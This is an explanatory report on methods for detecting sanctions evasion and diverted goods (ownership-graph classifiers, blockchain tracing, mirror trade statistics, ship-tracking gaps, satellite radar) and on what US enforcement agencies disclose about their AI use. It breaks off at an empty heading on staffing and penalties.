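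A graph neural network learns patterns from examples instead of using hand-set points. Each company starts with a list of numbers, such as its age and number of directors. In each round, the network combines a company's numbers with an average of its neighbours' numbers. Suppose an agent has set up 40 companies, 36 of which closed within a year. After one round, the agent's numbers reflect that 90% closure rate, and after two, so do the numbers of every company the agent set up, including one that opened last week. A final classifier turns the numbers into a score, and the agent's honest clients also look suspicious because their numbers reflect the same closure rate.

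### Tests on registries and leaks

*Money laundering and the detection of bad companies* (Jofre, Bosisio and colleagues, 2021) tested red flags on the largest scale, using 3,064,089 companies in nine European countries from a commercial ownership database. The labels came from a compliance firm's collection of sanctions lists. Of the companies, 117 matched a list entry themselves, and another 1,950 had a beneficial owner on a list.

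Each company received a score from 1 to 5 on three measures. The complexity measure counted the steps between a company and its ultimate owners and compared that number with the figure for firms of similar size in the same business, so that a multinational would not look unusual merely for having many layers. The secrecy measure was the share of owners in countries on tax or money-laundering blacklists. The third measure was the share of ultimate holders that were trusts, foundations or similar bodies with no identifiable owner. Several models then used these scores, plus country and sector, to separate flagged companies from an equal number of others.

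A simple statistical model detected 88% of companies with a sanctioned owner and wrongly flagged 15% of the rest. Its precision, the share of flagged companies that had a sanctioned owner, was 86%, but that figure depends on half the test companies having one. Across all three million companies, the same rates would flag about 458,000, of which some 1,700, or one in 270, would have a sanctioned owner.

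Much of the result also seems to come from geography. According to the study's country figures, about 1,530 of the 1,950 companies were British. Flagging every British company and no others would have caught 78% of the cases and wrongly flagged 13% of the rest. Flagging companies from Cyprus and Malta as well would have caught roughly 85% and wrongly flagged roughly 15%, almost the same as the model. The separate test on the 117 listed companies is also flawed, because Jofre and colleagues copied those cases tenfold before splitting the data into training and test sets. The test set therefore held 234 "sanctioned companies", nearly all of which the model must have seen in training.

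The published version, *Financial crime risk assessment* (Jofre, Bosisio and Riccardi, 2024), covers eight countries and 2.6 million firms, which is the size of the earlier data without Britain. It still finds that complex structures and owners in high-risk countries are associated with a higher likelihood of crime, so the measures are useful for deciding where to look first. But a company could count as having a sanctioned owner only if the database already named that owner, so neither version tests whether the measures find hidden owners.

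Tiwari, Gepp and Kumar (2021), in *Shell Companies*, worked on a much smaller scale, with 208 British companies that the campaign group Transparency International UK had named in corruption cases. They compared these with 205 others from the register, which they assumed were clean. They scored how central each company was in the network and how closely its links resembled those of other companies, then used decision trees to classify the companies from these scores. Tiwari, Gepp and Kumar (2025), in *Using data analytics to distinguish legitimate and illegitimate shell companies*, report accuracy of 88% to 98%, depending on the model. *Money Laundering*, an earlier account of the work, reports that the models correctly classified 94.8% of the illicit companies and 91.0% of the lawful ones on new data.

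If one company in a thousand were illicit, those rates would produce about 95 false alerts for each correct one. The comparison was probably also too easy, because companies that appear in the same corruption cases tend to share directors and addresses, while companies picked from a national register are seldom connected. The models may have learned to recognise companies from the same investigations.

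Bingham's 2026 study tested whether software can recover owners that someone has tried to hide. The data came from five leaks, including the Panama and Pandora Papers, which the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists has merged into one graph of 814,344 offshore entities. The leaked files name a beneficial owner in 84,172 cases. Bingham removed those ownership links and had the software identify the owner from the rest of the graph. In each case, it chose between the true owner and a decoy, another beneficial owner with a similar number of other links, so guessing would succeed half the time.

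| Owner's remaining links | Cases | True owner ranked above the decoy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17,303 | 50.0% |
| 1 | 32,614 | 55.9% |
| 2–3 | 29,542 | 66.5% |
| 4–7 | 3,417 | 74.8% |
| 8–15 | 881 | 78.1% |
| 16–40 | 239 | 76.4% |
| 41 or more | 176 | 95.5% |

These figures come from a simple measure of how closely the owner and the company connect through shared neighbours. A graph neural network did somewhat better for owners with links, at 67% to 87%, but it also scored exactly 50% for those with none. Bingham proves that no method that looks only at the graph's structure can do better for owners without links. Swapping two people who have no links leaves the graph unchanged, so any such method must give them the same score.

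In 20.6% of the cases, the owner had no other links, and in 94% the owner had three or fewer. Links helped only when they led towards the right company. In the Pandora Papers, owners were often linked to agents and addresses that served other companies, and the method did no better than chance even for owners with many links.

Picking between two people is also far easier than finding one among thousands. Even at 95.5% accuracy on pairs, an average of about 450 out of 10,000 similar people would rank above the true owner. Bingham did not measure precision or recall, but precision in such a search would be very low.

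The study also gives reason to distrust high scores elsewhere. When Bingham drew the decoys from people connected to the company, the success rate rose from 57.7% to 98.9%. The classifier had learned to pick the person with no visible connection, who was the owner by design. A vendor that claims to unmask hidden owners could get a high score this way without noticing the mistake.

### Tracing payments on blockchains

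A cryptocurrency blockchain such as Bitcoin's publicly records every payment made on it, but it identifies the parties only by addresses, which are strings of characters that anyone can create without giving a name.

Analysts start by grouping addresses. One Bitcoin payment can draw on several addresses, and spending from each requires its secret key, so analysts usually assume that a single party controls them all. Like other entity resolution, this can mistakenly merge different parties, because some services deliberately combine strangers' payments into one transaction. Analysts then look for a name for each group in seized computers, court papers, exchanges' records and OFAC's sanctions list, which has included cryptocurrency addresses since 2018. From a named group, they trace payments until the money reaches an exchange that verifies its customers' identities and can freeze an account.

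The number of payments separating an address from a sanctioned one is a poor measure of guilt. Exchanges pool customers' money, so many innocent users are linked to a sanctioned party within a few payments. Classifiers therefore also use behaviour, such as how quickly an address passes money on and how many counterparties it has.

*Population-Calibrated Graph Screening at 835-Million-Address Scale, with Label-Free Transfer to New Chains* (2026) describes a test of this approach with labels taken partly from public sanctions lists. The test measures the share of known cases the system catches when it can flag only a fixed proportion of all addresses, a limit similar to the one investigators face. Flagging 0.1% of 835 million addresses would produce 835,000 alerts.

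An earlier version of the system detected 59.6% of the known cases. This figure is hard to apply to sanctions because it combines two kinds of address, those that behave like criminal infrastructure and those run by autonomous AI agents. AI agents accounted for about 30% of the main training labels. The detection rate for criminal addresses alone could be higher or lower.

### What the labels and the registers leave out

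All these tests depend on labels from cases already found. *Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) formalizes the problem. A fraud label is reliable, but a company without one may be honest, may never have been audited, or may have committed fraud that an audit missed. If a fraction p of companies commit fraud and auditors miss a fraction η of those companies, the share with a label is (1 − η)p. The number of labels alone therefore doesn't determine how common fraud is. Ten confirmed offenders among 10,000 companies could mean that there were 20 and auditors caught half, or that there were 100 and auditors caught a tenth.

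The model in that paper assumes that auditors are equally likely to miss any offender. This is doubtful in sanctions work, where clumsy schemes are easier to catch than careful ones. A classifier trained on the clumsy schemes will tend to flag similar ones, and any careful scheme it happens to flag will count as a false positive. Evaders can also change their methods faster than the labels are updated, especially if AI helps them set up new companies.

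Labels in bank payment records are even less reliable. *AMLgentex* (2025), which presents a simulator for research on money laundering, notes that the transactions a bank reports to the authorities are not always confirmed cases, and that the authorities seldom tell the bank the outcome. Privacy rules also limit what banks can share about the customers they flag, so when money moves from one bank to a shell company's account at another, neither bank can see the whole pattern. A simulator avoids these problems by generating payments that the researcher already knows to be legitimate or laundering. It can also hide some of the labels to measure how much a detection method's performance drops. But it can contain only the schemes its designers thought of.

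The ownership data also has gaps. When a nominee holds shares or a directorship on another person's behalf, the register lists the nominee, so the 50% calculation uses the wrong owner. Britain's register of people with significant control generally covers only those with more than 25% of a company, so in the worked example neither X nor Q would have to appear on it for Z. It also gives stakes in bands, so a holder of exactly 50%, which is enough to block a company, falls in the same band as a holder of 26%. Separate shareholder filings can fill some of these gaps, but they list legal holders, who may be nominees.

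Access to ownership registers varies by country. The EU's highest court struck down general public access to beneficial ownership registers in November 2022, and a 2024 directive provides for access by people with a legitimate interest, such as journalists. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners to its register, which was never public. Open Ownership's *Leveraging shareholder data for beneficial ownership transparency* describes the difficulty of getting usable shareholder and beneficial ownership data for the same country. Zambia's data had no end dates, so the study had to treat every past stake as current. Bingham points out that public registers also miss the places that matter most in the leaks, such as the British Virgin Islands and the Cayman Islands.

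Checking names against other lists supplied little of the missing information. Only 0.04% of the owners in the leaks had a name that matched OFAC's list, and 94.6% of the owners without other links had a name that appeared nowhere else in the data.

Bingham therefore suggests looking at the firms that hide owners. The top 1% of intermediaries accounted for 62.7% of the incorporation links in the leaked data, and one address connected to about 37,000 points. Unlike the owners, these agents cannot do business without leaving records. But most companies at a busy address may be lawful, since small firms use formation agents to save money and large ones use them to register subsidiaries. A link to such an agent is a good reason to ask a customer for proof of ownership, but not to refuse the payment.

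## Detecting diverted goods in trade records, ship tracks and satellite images

Even if a buyer keeps its owner's name out of every register, the goods still have to cross borders, and most crossings leave a record in two countries. The exporting country's customs office records what left and its stated destination, and the importing country's records what arrived and where it came from. Analysts call these mirror records, because Malaysia's recorded exports of a product to China should roughly match China's recorded imports of it from Malaysia. A large gap may mean that a trader gave one of the offices a false destination or description, or declared nothing.

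### How large a gap is normal

Mirror records almost never match exactly. Most countries value exports at the port of departure and imports on arrival, so the import figure includes freight and insurance, which often add 5% to 10%. Goods that leave in December may arrive in January. The two customs offices may also classify the same machine differently under the Harmonised System, the international list that gives each type of product a six-digit code.

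Trade through a third country causes bigger discrepancies. An exporting country records the last destination it knows of, while an importing country usually records where the goods were made. If a Hong Kong trader buys toys from a factory in Guangdong and sells them to a buyer in Los Angeles, China may record an export to Hong Kong while the United States records an import from China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Customs-BoP Gap Is Not a Customs Problem* notes that trade through Hong Kong traditionally made US import figures higher than China's export figures. The gap averaged about 14% from 2010 to 2019.

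The direction of a gap between the two countries' figures can suggest who had a reason to lie. An importer avoiding duty declares less than the exporter did, so the exporting country's figure is higher. If a trader hides the destination from the exporting country but has no reason to hide the goods from customs on arrival, the importing country's figure is higher.

### Servers from Malaysia

China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI, a research group, reported the gap in September 2026 in its collection *Geopolitics of AI* and called it consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled to China.

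Freight and timing explain very little of the $3.2 billion difference. Adding 10% for freight and insurance raises Malaysia's figure to $0.66 billion. If a whole month's trade fell outside the two-year window at one end, that would explain about another $0.16 billion, leaving roughly $3 billion unexplained.

Smuggling would produce a gap in this direction. US rules forbid sending restricted chips from Malaysia to China without a licence, so the seller has a reason to declare a false destination to Malaysian customs. The offence is against US law, so the buyer has much less reason to deceive Chinese customs.

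However, lawful trade through a third country could produce the same gap. Malaysian factories assemble servers, and a distributor in Hong Kong or Singapore may buy them before selling them to China. Malaysia would then record an export to Hong Kong or Singapore, while China would record an import from Malaysia. An analyst could test this by adding up Malaysia's server exports to both places and checking how much went on to China. If the total is far below $3 billion, this explanation fails.

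Malaysia may also have recorded some of the servers as computer parts, or left out goods that only passed through its free-trade zones. Product codes are too broad to identify AI servers. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* notes that heading 8471 covers everything from cheap notebooks to Nvidia's most expensive AI servers. Even if all the goods were AI servers, some may have held chips that were legal to sell to China at the time, such as the H20 before April 2025.

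At $300,000 for an eight-chip server, the price in the earlier example of a diverted shipment, $3.2 billion would buy about 10,700 servers, or 85,000 chips. That is a small part of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling to China through 2025, 660,000 H100-equivalents (each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip). The mirror gap would also leave out any server that a smuggler misdescribed to both customs offices or sent through another country.

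Records of individual shipments cover fewer goods but give stronger evidence, because they often name the companies involved. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, or 0.4% of the Malaysian gap. Neither figure is an estimate of the whole smuggling trade, because C4ADS counted only the shipments it could trace and the gap probably includes lawful goods as well as smuggled ones.

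### Goods that vanished on the way through Russia

Economists have studied mirror records most closely in the case of Russia. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the EU and Britain banned exports of many goods to Russia, and their exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic rose sharply. These countries are in a customs union with Russia, so goods can move from them to Russia with few checks. Shipments from Europe can also cross Russia to reach these landlocked countries.

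Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2024), in *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions*, distinguish two ways that goods get to Russia despite sanctions. Some goods reach Kazakhstan, for example, and a trader there resells them to Russia. Others leave Germany with papers for Kazakhstan, enter Russia in transit and stay there. In the second case, Germany records an export but Kazakhstan records no import, so comparing the two countries' records shows that goods went missing.

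The study uses monthly trade figures from January 2017 to December 2023. It covers 2,182 six-digit product codes that EU sanctions affect at least in part, 1,379 codes for similar products, and 3,186 others. A rise in exports to Kazakhstan would be weak evidence of diversion by itself, since the country's economy may have been growing or demand for a product may have risen everywhere. Chupilkin and colleagues therefore use a triple difference, which compares trade before and after the sanctions, between the suspect countries and the rest of the world, and between sanctioned and unsanctioned goods.

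Suppose exports of sanctioned goods to Kazakhstan rise from 100 to 180, while exports of other goods there rise from 100 to 140. The ratio of sanctioned to other goods is then 180/140, or 1.29. If exports to the rest of the world rise from 100 to 110 for sanctioned goods and from 100 to 105 for other goods, the same ratio there is 1.05. Dividing 1.29 by 1.05 gives 1.23, so exports of sanctioned goods to Kazakhstan are 23% higher than the general growth in exports to Kazakhstan and worldwide demand for those goods can explain.

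In the real data, the extra rise was between 20% and 45%, depending on the type of goods. Sanctioned and unsanctioned goods had followed similar trends before March 2022. New routes appeared within two to four months of the sanctions. About half of the additional EU and UK exports to the three countries in 2022–23 never appeared in those countries' import records. Exports were missing in this way 30% to 50% more often in sanctioned product groups.

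Unsanctioned goods went missing too, so sanctions cannot be the only cause. Many Western firms had voluntarily stopped selling to Russia, and traders may have used the same route to supply their products. Some importers in Kazakhstan may also have under-declared goods to avoid tax. The triple difference removes the effect of under-declaration only if that effect changed equally for sanctioned and unsanctioned goods.

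Half of the additional exports vanished, but the additional exports were small compared with the trade Russia lost. In *The Eurasian Roundabout*, a later version of the work, Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2025) estimate that the two routes together offset less than 10% of the sanctions' impact. For many individual products, though, they replaced more than half of the lost direct exports. If direct sales of a bearing fell by €10 million and sales through the three neighbours rose by €6 million, the increase would replace 60% of the lost sales, which could matter a great deal to a factory that needs the bearing. Russian buyers also paid substantially more per unit, whether the goods came directly or indirectly.

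The 10% figure does not cover every way of replacing the goods. Exports from China and Turkey to Russia rose from about the middle of 2022, particularly in sanctioned goods, and according to the 2024 paper this increase was more important than the Caucasus and Central Asian routes. *Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates from Russian customs data that imports of the sanctioned products from the sanctioning countries fell by 55%. The European Court of Auditors' *EU trade sanctions against the Russian Federation* (2026) concludes that the sanctions largely stopped direct exports of the goods Russia's military needs most, but that circumvention remains a problem.

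The EU banned the transit of dual-use goods through Russia in February 2023 and extended the ban to industrial goods that June. Lost-in-transit trade in dual-use goods then fell somewhat relative to such trade in other goods. The fall supports the view that the missing goods had been staying in Russia, although the growing threat of US penalties on middlemen may also have contributed. Chupilkin and colleagues also found much less roundabout trade in products that usually rely on bank finance, which suggests that banks' checks deterred some of this trade.

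The figures can include legal trade because a product code counts as sanctioned even if the ban covers only part of it. The whole sparkling-wine code counts because of champagne, for example, though prosecco was exempt. Contracts signed before the sanctions could also lawfully continue for months. The figures are national totals, so they cannot identify a trader or prove that any one shipment broke the law.

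Researchers can avoid some of these problems by estimating how much two countries should trade and comparing that with how much they actually trade. The usual tool is a gravity model, in which trade rises with the size of both economies and falls with the distance between them. *Measuring and Understanding Unexplained Trade* (Ahmad and Phillips, 2026) uses one and finds high levels of unexplained trade between Russia and its neighbours. This is weaker evidence of evasion than the transit losses, because shared languages, Soviet-era supply chains and the customs union could also raise trade above the model's prediction.

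In *Dodging Trade Sanctions?*, Scheckenhofer, Teti and Wanner (2025) find that after the war began, countries friendly to Russia became 20 percentage points more likely than neutral countries to export military goods to it. This estimate measures whether any trade took place, not how much.

Governments can also stop publishing the figures these methods depend on. The Insider, an investigative news outlet, found that around 180 categories of sanctioned goods had disappeared from Russian customs data at the end of 2024. The records showed no such imports for early 2025, although by the outlet's count Russia imported more than $5.7 billion of sanctioned goods in the first three months of that year. A mirror comparison that uses only partner countries' export figures can still work if the goods' export papers were accurate.

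### Searching customs data for outliers

Records of individual transactions allow finer tests than national totals. *Decision to leave* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues, 2024) used records of Russian imports that include trademarks and found a sharp drop in goods under Western trademarks after the sanctions began. *Red Flags at the Border*, a 2026 European Bank for Reconstruction and Development working paper by the same economists, applies machine learning to detecting sanctions evasion.

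Customs records lack the labels needed to train a classifier to detect diverted goods. A sanctioned product code doesn't prove an offence, and careless smugglers are over-represented among the shipments that officers have stopped, as they were in the company data.

Anomaly detection does not need labelled data. *Pattern Recognition of Ozone-Depleting Substance Exports in Global Trade Data* (Bin Ramli, 2025) combines several such methods to search 100,000 records from the UN's trade database for illegal trade in chemicals that the Montreal Protocol restricts.

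K-means clustering sorts trade records into as many groups as the analyst chooses in advance. The program starts with one centre point per group, assigns each record to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its records, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Bin Ramli used four groups and two measurements, the logarithms of each record's value and weight. The resulting groups described patterns of ordinary trade, such as light, expensive goods and heavy, cheap ones.

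The study's 1,351 price outliers came from a simpler rule based on the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the data. If the middle half of prices under one code runs from $4 to $8 a kilogram, the range is $4. The usual rule flags prices more than 1.5 times the range above or below those limits, so above $14 or below −$2. Because prices aren't negative, the rule could never flag one as too low in this example, even though under-declaring value is a common customs fraud. Bin Ramli removed 63 records of less than a kilogram as probable data errors and queued the other 1,288 for customs review.

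The isolation forest had a different job, finding rare "mega-trades". It builds many random decision trees. Each tree picks a measurement at random, picks a random value at which to split the records in two, and carries on splitting each part. A record far from the rest tends to end up alone after a few splits, while one in a dense crowd takes many. The standard score is

2^(−h/c)

where h is the record's average number of splits across the trees and c is the average expected for a sample of that size. With 256 records in each tree, c is about 10.2. A record that takes 10.2 splits scores 0.5, and one that takes only 4 scores about 0.76. The analyst still has to choose the score that counts as anomalous, which largely fixes how many anomalies there will be.

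Bin Ramli offers two validations, neither based on seizures or convictions. For the first, Bin Ramli trained another model to predict the study's risk score and found that vague descriptions and high value mattered most. This explains how the score works, but not whether it identifies smugglers. The second is a surge of very large trades in early 2021 that coincided with a new US law on refrigerant gases. Lawful companies also change their orders when rules change, so the surge confirms only that the method can detect unusual trade.

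The UN database generally holds totals for each product and pair of countries over a period, so one record can combine many shipments. An odd price may come from different chemicals sharing one code, and even if it doesn't, a customs officer would still have to find the shipment responsible. Officers could measure how well the flags work by inspecting some flagged shipments and a random sample of unflagged ones. If they found offences in 5 of 100 flagged shipments and in 1 of 100 others, the flags would be useful even though 95% of them were false positives.

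In *Pattern Recognition of Aluminium Arbitrage in Global Trade Data*, Bin Ramli (2025) applied an isolation forest to differences between reported exports and imports of aluminium. The data contained unit prices above $160 a kilogram, which Bin Ramli reads as a sign of money laundering. The paper describes the persistent gap between world exports and imports as a coordinated effort to hide goods. But it also mentions that large ports such as Rotterdam inflate trade figures with goods that only pass through them, which can explain at least part of the gap without any coordination.

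The aluminium study also tests first digits against Benford's law. In many datasets that span several orders of magnitude, the first digit is d with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/d), so about 30% of values begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. People who invent values often spread the digits too evenly. Bin Ramli found that East Asian export values departed from the law and took this as a sign of likely fraud, but standard prices or fixed order sizes can also cause departures. *Robust inference under Benford's law* (2025), which deals with customs fraud, adds that a trader may label steel as machinery parts or declare a false country of origin, neither of which has to change the digits of the price.

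Customs agencies have more data than researchers do. A US plan would compare shipment data with routing histories, factories' production capacity and X-ray images of containers, according to Fortune's *Trump trade enforcers deploy AI in tariff evasion crackdown* (2026).

### Ships that stop broadcasting

Ship tracking works best for bulky cargoes such as oil. A large tanker carries more than 200,000 tonnes of crude and spends weeks at sea. The 10,700 servers in the Malaysian example would weigh around 1,400 tonnes. Some fifteen cargo flights could carry them, and they would then not appear in ship-tracking data.

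International rules require large ships to carry a transmitter for the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which broadcasts the ship's identity, position, heading and speed so that other ships can avoid it. Receivers on shore and on satellites pick up the signals. The position normally comes from satellite navigation, while the crew enter details such as the destination and the draught, which is how deep the hull sits in the water. A crew can switch off the transmitter or broadcast false information.

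When a ship's tracking signal disappears, analysts first check whether receivers were still picking up other ships nearby, since the gap may only mean poor reception. They then compare the length of the gap with the distance the ship covered. Suppose a tanker disappears for five days and reappears 300 nautical miles away. At 12 knots the trip takes 25 hours, so nearly four days are unexplained. If the tanker's draught has also increased from 12 to 20 metres, it probably loaded cargo during the gap.

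Analysts can also spot false ship signals by looking for physically impossible movements. A tanker would have to travel at 300 knots to report two positions 300 nautical miles and an hour apart. Other signs are a position on dry land, one identity number in two oceans at once, or a satellite image that shows empty water at the ship's reported position.

A missing signal can also have an innocent cause. Captains may switch off AIS where they fear an attack, equipment fails, and jamming of satellite navigation has been widespread in the Black Sea and the Baltic since 2022. Repeated gaps near the same sanctioned terminal are therefore much stronger grounds for suspicion than a single gap.

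In *Charting the Uncharted*, Fernández-Villaverde, Li and colleagues (2025) used a clustering model to identify ships that engage in this "dark shipping", and they estimate that these ships carry around two-fifths of recorded seaborne crude. The share jumped when the G7 rich countries' price cap on Russian oil took effect in December 2022, as one would expect if tankers were hiding from sanctions.

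The two-fifths figure is not an estimate of illegal oil, because countries such as India and China did not adopt the Western sanctions, and even Western shippers can lawfully carry Russian oil sold below the cap. As in the ozone study, clustering alone gives no error rate, because there are no labelled cases to check it against.

### Satellite images

Satellites can detect "dark" ships, which are not broadcasting their position over the Automatic Identification System (AIS). Optical images may show a ship's shape and sometimes its deck layout, but not through cloud or at night. Radar satellites send out their own signal, so they work in the dark and in bad weather, and metal hulls stand out brightly against water. Software marks the bright objects in a radar image, estimates their length and looks for an AIS signal from a ship of similar size at that place and time. Any object without a match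 is a possible dark ship. Since one satellite may pass over the same spot only every few days, a tanker can load and leave between images.

*Watching Trade from Space* (Jung, 2025) measures activity at whole ports and does not try to identify ships. It compares successive radar images of a square of about 28 square kilometres around each port and adds up how much each pixel changed. Ships coming and going or cranes moving containers produce large changes. A model combines this total with night-time lights and 90 facts about each port, such as its depth and number of cranes, to predict how much trade the port handles.

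Jung tested the model only on ports left out of its training data. After training on US ports, it ranked 113 European ports with a correlation of 0.58 with their true order, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. Training on Europe and testing on the United States gave 0.62. When one port handled at least twenty times as much trade as another, the model put them in the right order 88% of the time. When their trade was within a factor of 1.6, it was right 53% of the time, close to chance.

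AIS is far better where ships broadcast normally. Across US ports, estimates from AIS data correlated at 0.90 with official statistics, compared with 0.66 for Jung's satellite index. The satellite index is useful mainly where ships have a reason to stop broadcasting. Jung applied it to Russia, which publishes no trade figures for individual ports.

For three years before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the ratio of the satellite index to AIS tonnage stayed flat at Russian ports. It then rose by a factor of about 2.2 (0.79 log points) at Baltic and Black Sea ports, but not at ports in the east. AIS tonnage at the western ports fell by roughly half, while the satellite index barely moved. The ratio rose most at the Kavkaz oil terminal in the Kerch Strait and at Vysotsk on the Baltic, a port that Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues had also linked to dark shipping.

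When Jung randomly reassigned the ports to east and west, a gap this large appeared 6.3% of the time for tonnage and 4% for port calls. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, though the possibility is not negligible for tonnage. Jamming and wartime precautions would also remove AIS signals from western ports after February 2022 without affecting the radar, so some missing signals may belong to ships that were not evading sanctions.

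The Russian ports were also a hard case for the model because all but two of the 35 were among the least similar to the US ports it had trained on. One of the two radar satellites failed in December 2021, and the share of Russian port-months with usable images fell from 87% to 68%. Dropping the ports that disappeared from the data hardly changed Jung's separate estimate that trade had shifted towards the Far East. However, that estimate was weaker, and the shift no longer appeared when the model trained on European ports instead.

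The radar can show that a berth was busy but not what crossed it, so Jung does not convert the western gap into tonnes of oil. To link a busy berth to a sanctioned cargo, an investigator would also need to identify the ship, perhaps from a sharper image, and find out what it loaded and who bought the cargo.

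## What enforcement agencies say they do with AI, and what their record shows

Customs officers can open containers that satellites can only photograph, and export-control agents can demand a company's emails. Both also hold records of individual shipments that outside researchers lack, so machine learning ought to be more useful to them than to anyone else. US agencies have to publish lists of what they use it for.

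### What the public inventories contain

Each year US agencies report their AI uses to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House. The 2025 inventory has 3,611 entries from 56 agencies, about twice as many as the year before, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The inventory is incomplete by design, because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) exempts the Defense Department and lets agencies certify their use of ordinary commercial software in bulk. The Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence Use Cases Inventory*, named after a September 2026 executive order, covers only "non-classified and non-sensitive" uses. Software that picks out smugglers could easily count as sensitive, so a missing entry is weak evidence that an agency has no such tool.

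Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reports that US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) accounted for 83 of the 238 AI uses that the Department of Homeland Security listed for 2025. One entry in the department's *AI Use Case Inventory* describes software, already in use, that searches social media and other public sources for signs of immigration and customs violations. An officer or analyst then checks what it finds. A 2025 presentation to APEC, a forum of Pacific Rim economies, describes CBP using AI to detect unusual patterns in trade data and to choose which shipments to inspect. It describes the AI's risk assessments as more accurate than traditional ones, but confirming that would require error rates for both.

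In October 2025 CBP also awarded the supply-chain company Exiger a multi-million-dollar contract for a platform called Trade AI, according to BriefGlance's *AI-Powered Supply Chain Security*, which relies on the vendor's claims. A more ambitious project, an AI-enabled "detective border" that would look for inconsistencies in shipment records, was still in development in September 2026. Its main targets are importers who send goods through low-tariff countries, according to the law firm Cooley's briefing *White House Steps Up Trade Fraud Enforcement With AI* (2026). Smuggled AI servers leave the United States or never enter it, so CBP would have to adapt the system to catch them.

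Results from agencies' AI tools are much harder to find than descriptions of the tools. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* found that an earlier inventory included performance information for only 16% of the department's contractor-built tools. Senators have asked CBP how it tests and audits its AI, and whether traders can challenge decisions based on it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Senators Probe How CBP Is Using AI for Trade Mission* (2026).

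CBP already has a way to answer part of that question, because it inspects some shipments at random to estimate how many break the rules. On HSDF The Podcast, a speaker with 30 years' service said that officers had long done much better than this random selection, and took this as evidence that people outperform technology. But beating random selection does not show that officers would beat a trained model. CBP could use the same random sample to test the model by comparing how often each method finds an offence.

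Most of the AI uses the Treasury has published concern tax. National Taxpayers Union's *Keeping Humans in the Loop* counts sixty such uses at the Internal Revenue Service in the department's January 2026 inventory. OFAC works on a platform called the Treasury OFAC System. In January 2026 the Treasury Department (2026) updated the platform's privacy assessment because OFAC was adding web portals for people seeking removal from the sanctions list and for companies reporting their own violations. The assessment form has a box for any system that operates "in whole or in part using AI". OFAC left it blank in January and again in the version that the Treasury Department dated March 2026. The assessment covers only this platform, and OFAC may use AI elsewhere, for example in commercial software for tracing cryptocurrency.

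In December 2025 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects banks' reports of suspicious activity, announced a "data-driven" operation on more than 100 money-transfer and similar businesses near the Mexican border. It led to six notices of investigation and over 50 warning-style letters, according to NASCUS's *Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) Updates*. The operation concerned money laundering, and "data-driven" does not necessarily mean that FinCEN used AI, since the term also covers sorting records by a few simple rules. FinCEN's clearest figures for an AI system are three decades old. By early 1995 a rule-based program had checked some 20 million cash transactions and produced over 400 reports for investigators, covering about $1 billion of possible laundering. These figures do not show how many of the suspicions were correct.

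The best-documented idea for using AI at BIS comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank. IAPS tested whether LLMs could do commodity classification, which means matching a product's specifications to the right category of controlled goods. In *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification*, IAPS calls the early results promising, recommends tests with more realistic inputs and a wider range of items, and urges BIS to start a pilot. Using LLMs this way would free licensing staff for other cases, but it would not find smugglers, who usually know what category their goods are in.

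European authorities publish less about their tools. National authorities enforce EU sanctions, so there is no single agency whose tools an outsider could list. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be registered, but the public cannot see the entries for law enforcement and border control. Its preamble says that tools customs authorities use for administrative proceedings should not count as high-risk law-enforcement systems. In Britain, the Treasury's Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), which enforces financial sanctions, depends heavily on banks and other firms, which must by law report suspected breaches.

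### How BIS finds diverted goods

BIS starts with the records exporters file. It processed about 30,500 licence applications in 2025, each listing a buyer and an intended use. Exporters also file declarations for many shipments that need no licence. Investigators can check whether the same buyer appears in both sets of records with a different address or business.

Tips come from competitors, employees and banks. Since 2022, FinCEN and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) have asked banks to put agreed key terms in their reports of suspected export evasion, so that investigators can find the reports with an ordinary text search. Companies also report themselves, because BIS reduces penalties for those that do. When it announced one recent settlement, BIS cited the case as an example of the benefits of voluntary disclosure and credited its New York field office with the investigation.

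The agency also visits buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* counts 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the year to September 2025. Only 54 took place before the agency decided on a licence, or about one for every 565 applications. The other 1,786 were of goods that had already shipped, and officers stationed at US embassies and consulates did most of them. In China the officers need the commerce ministry's cooperation, so their visits are seldom a surprise.

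US agents sometimes hide location trackers in shipments they already suspect. Reuters reported in August 2025 that they had done so in selected shipments of AI servers, usually with BIS involved and sometimes with Homeland Security investigators or the FBI. A tracker can show that a crate declared for one country went to another, which is far stronger evidence than an odd pattern in trade data. But agents have to know which crate to track, and smugglers have learned to expect trackers. In one US criminal complaint from the same month, a defendant warned another to watch for them. Proposals for location verification would build a similar check into the chips themselves.

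AI could help most in choosing where to send officers and trackers, but officers would still have to make the visits. If a program flagged 1% of licence applications for a visit, BIS would need about 305 pre-licence checks a year, nearly six times as many as it made.

### Staff, money and penalties

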